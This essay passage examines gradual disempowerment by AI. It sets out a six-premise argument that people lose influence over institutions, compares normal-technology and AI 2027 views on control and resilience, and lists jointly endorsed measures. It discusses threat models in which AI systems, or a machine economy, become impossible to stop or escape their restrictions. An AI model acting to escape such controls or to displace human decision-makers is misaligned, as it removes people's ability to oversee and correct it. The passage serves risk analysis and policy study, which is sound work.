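### What "prepotent" leaves out

AI is prepotent only if humanity could not stop its effects even if everyone alive agreed to try. For most of a gradual decline, people could stop it quite easily if they all agreed to limit what AI may do and rehire people. The danger is that they never agree, but because they could still stop the decline if they did, the AI involved would not be prepotent until very late, if ever.

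Critch and Krueger use "extinctive" for a related case, AI that leads humanity to extinction even though people could prevent this at every point. They write that this case may be very important but set it aside, partly because they suspect that prepotent AI would make the Earth unsurvivable by default. If so, few systems would be extinctive but survivable.

Critch and Krueger treat extinctive AI as a type of prepotent AI, which causes a transformation that people can't stop, though they might survive it. Even prepotent AI is a narrower category than the gradual case, because in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Krueger co-wrote five years later, people might remain able to stop the transformation for decades.

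One reason countries might not keep people in charge is that coordination is difficult. Suppose ten countries would all prefer to have people run their ministries, but each fears that the other nine will let AI make faster decisions. All ten may then hand decisions to AI, even though none of them wanted to. Critch and Krueger give the similar example of carbon emissions, which countries keep producing for local economic reasons despite the danger of their combined emissions.

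Another reason is dependence. If hospitals and food deliveries run on AI, switching it off could kill a lot of people. By the strict definition, humanity can still stop the AI, but few governments would risk that many deaths.

Dependence on AI may eventually make it impossible to stop using it. If everyone who could run the electricity grid without AI has retired, people won't be able to relearn those skills quickly enough, even if everyone agrees to stop. Critch and Krueger allow for something like this when they point out that an AI technology could become unsurvivable after deployment because humanity had become more vulnerable, even if the technology hadn't changed.

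They also describe an economy in which autonomous corporations have replaced human institutions. Some mine raw materials and others turn them into machines, until together they can expand without human workers or customers. People then have nothing to bargain with. The machine economy as a whole could be prepotent, although nobody set out to build a prepotent system. Regulators who tested each new model for prepotence could miss this.

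### A risk argument with no date

The gradual argument needs no premise about speed. One version runs as follows.

1. Institutions serve ordinary people largely because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI will eventually be able to do most of what institutions need people for, at a lower cost.
3. Competition will eventually lead most institutions to use AI in place of people, including for important decisions.
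4. As institutions need people less, they will serve them less well, unless people set up other protections.
5. People will fail to set up adequate protections while they still have the power to do so.
6. Once people have lost that power, they will be unable to regain it.

So people will permanently lose most of their influence over the institutions they live under.

The argument is the same whether the change takes ten years or a hundred. It keeps the linking premise's assumption that AI will eventually spread widely, but drops the assumption that it will spread quickly. Evidence that offices take thirty years to reorganise does not by itself count against any of the six premises.

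Narayanan and Kapoor accept something close to premise 2. According to the joint statement in Asterisk, they expect that AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run. But they think people will still have plenty to do, including controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them, so they reject the part of premise 3 about important decisions. If they are right, institutions will still need people, who will keep some of the leverage that premise 1 describes.

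Slow change seems most relevant to Premise 5, because people would have longer to agree on protections. Premise 6 is hard to judge from history. Many peoples have regained lost freedoms, but their rulers still needed workers and soldiers.

The argument's conclusion is about human influence, and extinction would require further steps. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility that AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy, or that suppliers might stop producing necessities that few people could still pay for. But an owner with even a small share of a vastly richer economy might live very well.

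*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintended risk produced by many AI systems together. Its main example is people who lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford to live. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, in how society integrates AI and meets people's needs. Advocates of the normal-technology view also want more attention to this stage.

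### The normal-technology answer

The normal-technology answer to gradual risk starts from the idea that slow adoption leaves time to correct mistakes. If AI spreads over decades, the first hospitals and banks to use it will discover many of its faults before the rest adopt it, and legislators can change the rules and observe the effects. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

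They also think people can limit AI's power from outside the system. A bank might let an AI prepare payments but require a separate program and a member of staff to release them. The limit would then hold whatever the AI was trying to do. In the joint statement, both camps say that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. The *AI 2027* camp accepts such controls for weaker systems but expects them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The AI Futures Project rejects the normal-technology thesis that control is enough without alignment.

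The last part of the answer is resilience (the ability to absorb shocks and recover), which Kapoor and colleagues say "must become central". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, by Kapoor and Narayanan, gives the early internet as an example. When self-spreading programs began to cause billions of dollars of damage, software companies improved browsers and operating systems, paid people to report flaws and got better at fixing them. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit the change was painful, and that for a time teenagers could bring down major websites.

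They contrast this with keeping dangerous AI out of people's hands, which relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made models much cheaper to train could defeat it. Resilience spreads the defences across society. According to a summary of the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures into four groups:

- protecting democratic institutions and civil society;
- building the technical and policy skills that defence requires;
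- taking steps that would help however AI develops;
- taking steps that make sense if AI stays under human control.

Resilience can involve changing institutions. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they want governments to use that time for serious reform.

This reply is strongest against premise 3 of the gradual argument, because outside limits would stop institutions from handing over important decisions. But the people who set the limits can also loosen them. For example, the software company that doubled its pull requests let AI take over much of the code review because managers wanted more code and human review was holding it up, not because any AI escaped its restrictions. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure everywhere, and argue that making each AI do what its designers intend won't relieve it. Their argument is therefore a challenge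 to people who rely on alignment as well as those who rely on control.

The case for spreading defences across society also depends on the defences failing independently. Suppose a country has five safeguards, such as its courts and its press, and each has a one-in-five chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all five fail about once in 3,000 cases. If one cause can disable them all, the chance of all five failing could be as high as one in five. Kulveit and colleagues think replacing people with AI is such a cause, because it would weaken every institution.

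Kapoor and Narayanan's examples of resilience are mostly about misuse, where defenders can repair a flaw or screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences. It's less obvious how anyone would repair a government that no longer needed its citizens. In his slides, Narayanan wrote of catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track," but the later Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls the US government's record on resilience underwhelming, and blames veto points and procedures that have accumulated over decades. That is some evidence for premise 5.

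### When does time help?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Critch and Krueger date the discovery that CFCs damage the ozone layer to 1973, and by 1987 governments had agreed to ban their production. Fourteen years was enough time to agree on a ban because scientists could measure the damage, a fairly small number of companies made the gases, and substitutes were available.

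Fossil fuels are a less encouraging example, because by the time most people understood the danger, economies ran on coal and oil and millions of people earned their living from them. Engines had spread slowly, which gave people time to build power stations and suburbs that made the problem harder to correct.

Slow adoption helps most when people can see a harm and easily reverse it. If an AI system that sorts emergency patients overlooks strokes, the first few hospitals to use it may find the fault while the others still use nurses. Those first hospitals can go back to the old method the same afternoon, and fewer patients suffer than in a fast rollout. The same is true of biased hiring software and unreliable legal advice, provided that somebody checks the results.

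A slow transition can destroy skills more thoroughly than a fast one. Suppose accountants work for forty years, their ages are evenly spread, and firms stop training new ones. After three years, 7.5% of them have retired, and firms could hire back the rest if the AI proved unreliable. After thirty years, 75% have retired, and the rest are in the last ten years of their careers.

Kulveit and colleagues think people could begin losing skills before AI can do the work, because employers and students won't invest in skills they expect to become useless. Critch and Krueger worry about a broader decline, in which people who rely on machines become mentally and physically weaker and then mismanage the dangerous technologies they have inherited. They recommend tracking abilities such as literacy, numeracy and attention span so that people notice if they fall.

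A slower transformation also gives people more time to acquire an interest in keeping things as they are. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI and who defend its expansion. After three years they might be a few companies and their staff. After thirty they could include most pension funds. Early choices also become harder to change as organisations build routines around them. The British Parliament, for example, settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks in 1846, and the longer a network grows, the more track has to be replaced to change the width.

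A thirty-year lag therefore gives people fewer than thirty useful years to correct their mistakes, because they may notice little at the start and be unable to change much by the end. Slow diffusion weakens premise 5 if people build protections early, when the need is least obvious, but it may strengthen premise 6 if they wait for clear harm.

### Three years or thirty

How long institutions take to reorganise once AI can do most office work affects what governments should do first. The table compares the priorities if this takes up to three years and if it takes thirty.

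| Problem | If the lag is three years | If the lag is thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Income support for many people at once | Steady retraining, and continued hiring of beginners |
| Lost skills | Lists of recently displaced workers who could return | Regular practice without AI, and paid posts for people who keep essential skills |
| Public revenue | Temporary taxes on AI profits | A gradual change in taxation, with safeguards so that governments still answer to citizens |
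| Important decisions | A simple rule that people must approve them | Repeated checks that the people who approve them still understand them |
| Measurement | Frequent figures on layoffs and prices | Long records of labour's share and of who makes decisions |

If the transition took thirty years, governments could test policies before adopting them widely. The United States would hold at least seven presidential elections in that time, whereas a three-year transition could begin and end between two elections. Voters would have more chances to correct a bad policy, though each election would be about only a small part of the change.

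Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of output separately from labour's and capital's, and the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems mostly make. They also suggest tracking how complicated laws become, since people can't easily challenge laws they don't understand. Thirty years of such figures would be very useful, but someone would have to start collecting them now.

The other remedies in *Gradual Disempowerment* are harder. Governments could require human oversight, tax AI revenue, or restrict AI systems from owning assets. Kulveit and colleagues expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit reduces profits, the more companies will gain by evading it. They also propose faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that bargain on people's behalf, and research on how a whole society of people and AI systems could keep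 serving human interests. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. A long lag would therefore be valuable because it gives researchers more time to look for one, though it wouldn't guarantee that they succeed.

The case against emergency powers is stronger if transformation takes decades. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't responsible for those harms, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A government might defend such measures for three years, but over thirty years it would have to keep extending them to cheaper models and new technologies, and citizens might lose influence to the powers meant to protect them.

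Kasirzadeh recommends centralised oversight of advanced AI development to address decisive risks, and a network of bodies in different sectors to watch for harms that build up. If adoption lags by thirty years, the network should get a larger share of the money than it otherwise would. The central body remains just as urgent, because slow adoption in offices doesn't delay dangers that require few users.

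### What both camps endorsed

Nobody knows how long the lag will be, so measures that make sense either way are especially attractive. In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and the three *AI 2027* authors agreed on quite a few in their joint statement:

- invest in alignment research, but don't rely on alignment as the only defence;
- keep current AI systems from having autonomous control of critical systems, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decision-making;
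- require developers to disclose their safety measures, with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers;
- build enough expertise inside governments to follow what AI can do and how it is spreading;
- encourage useful AI products to spread through the economy;
- watch for rapid improvement in AI that a company keeps secret.

The second measure is the most relevant to the gradual argument because it would prevent some of the handovers in premise 3, but it covers only current AI systems. *AI 2027* adds that handing over important decisions may eventually make sense, once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are safe. Kulveit and colleagues would object even then, because a perfectly obedient AI can still make citizens unnecessary.

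The fifth is the most awkward. Both camps favour diffusion because it brings benefits and teaches defenders how to use AI, though they say they don't mean forcing AI into everything as fast as possible. But in the gradual argument, people lose their influence through diffusion. A hospital that uses AI to help its nurses and one that uses it to replace them both count as adopters, and the joint statement doesn't distinguish between them.

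The disclosure rules have a similar limitation. The public would learn a good deal about what AI companies build, but very little about which decisions a tax office or an insurer had handed over to AI. To notice gradual disempowerment, governments would also need reports from the organisations that use AI.
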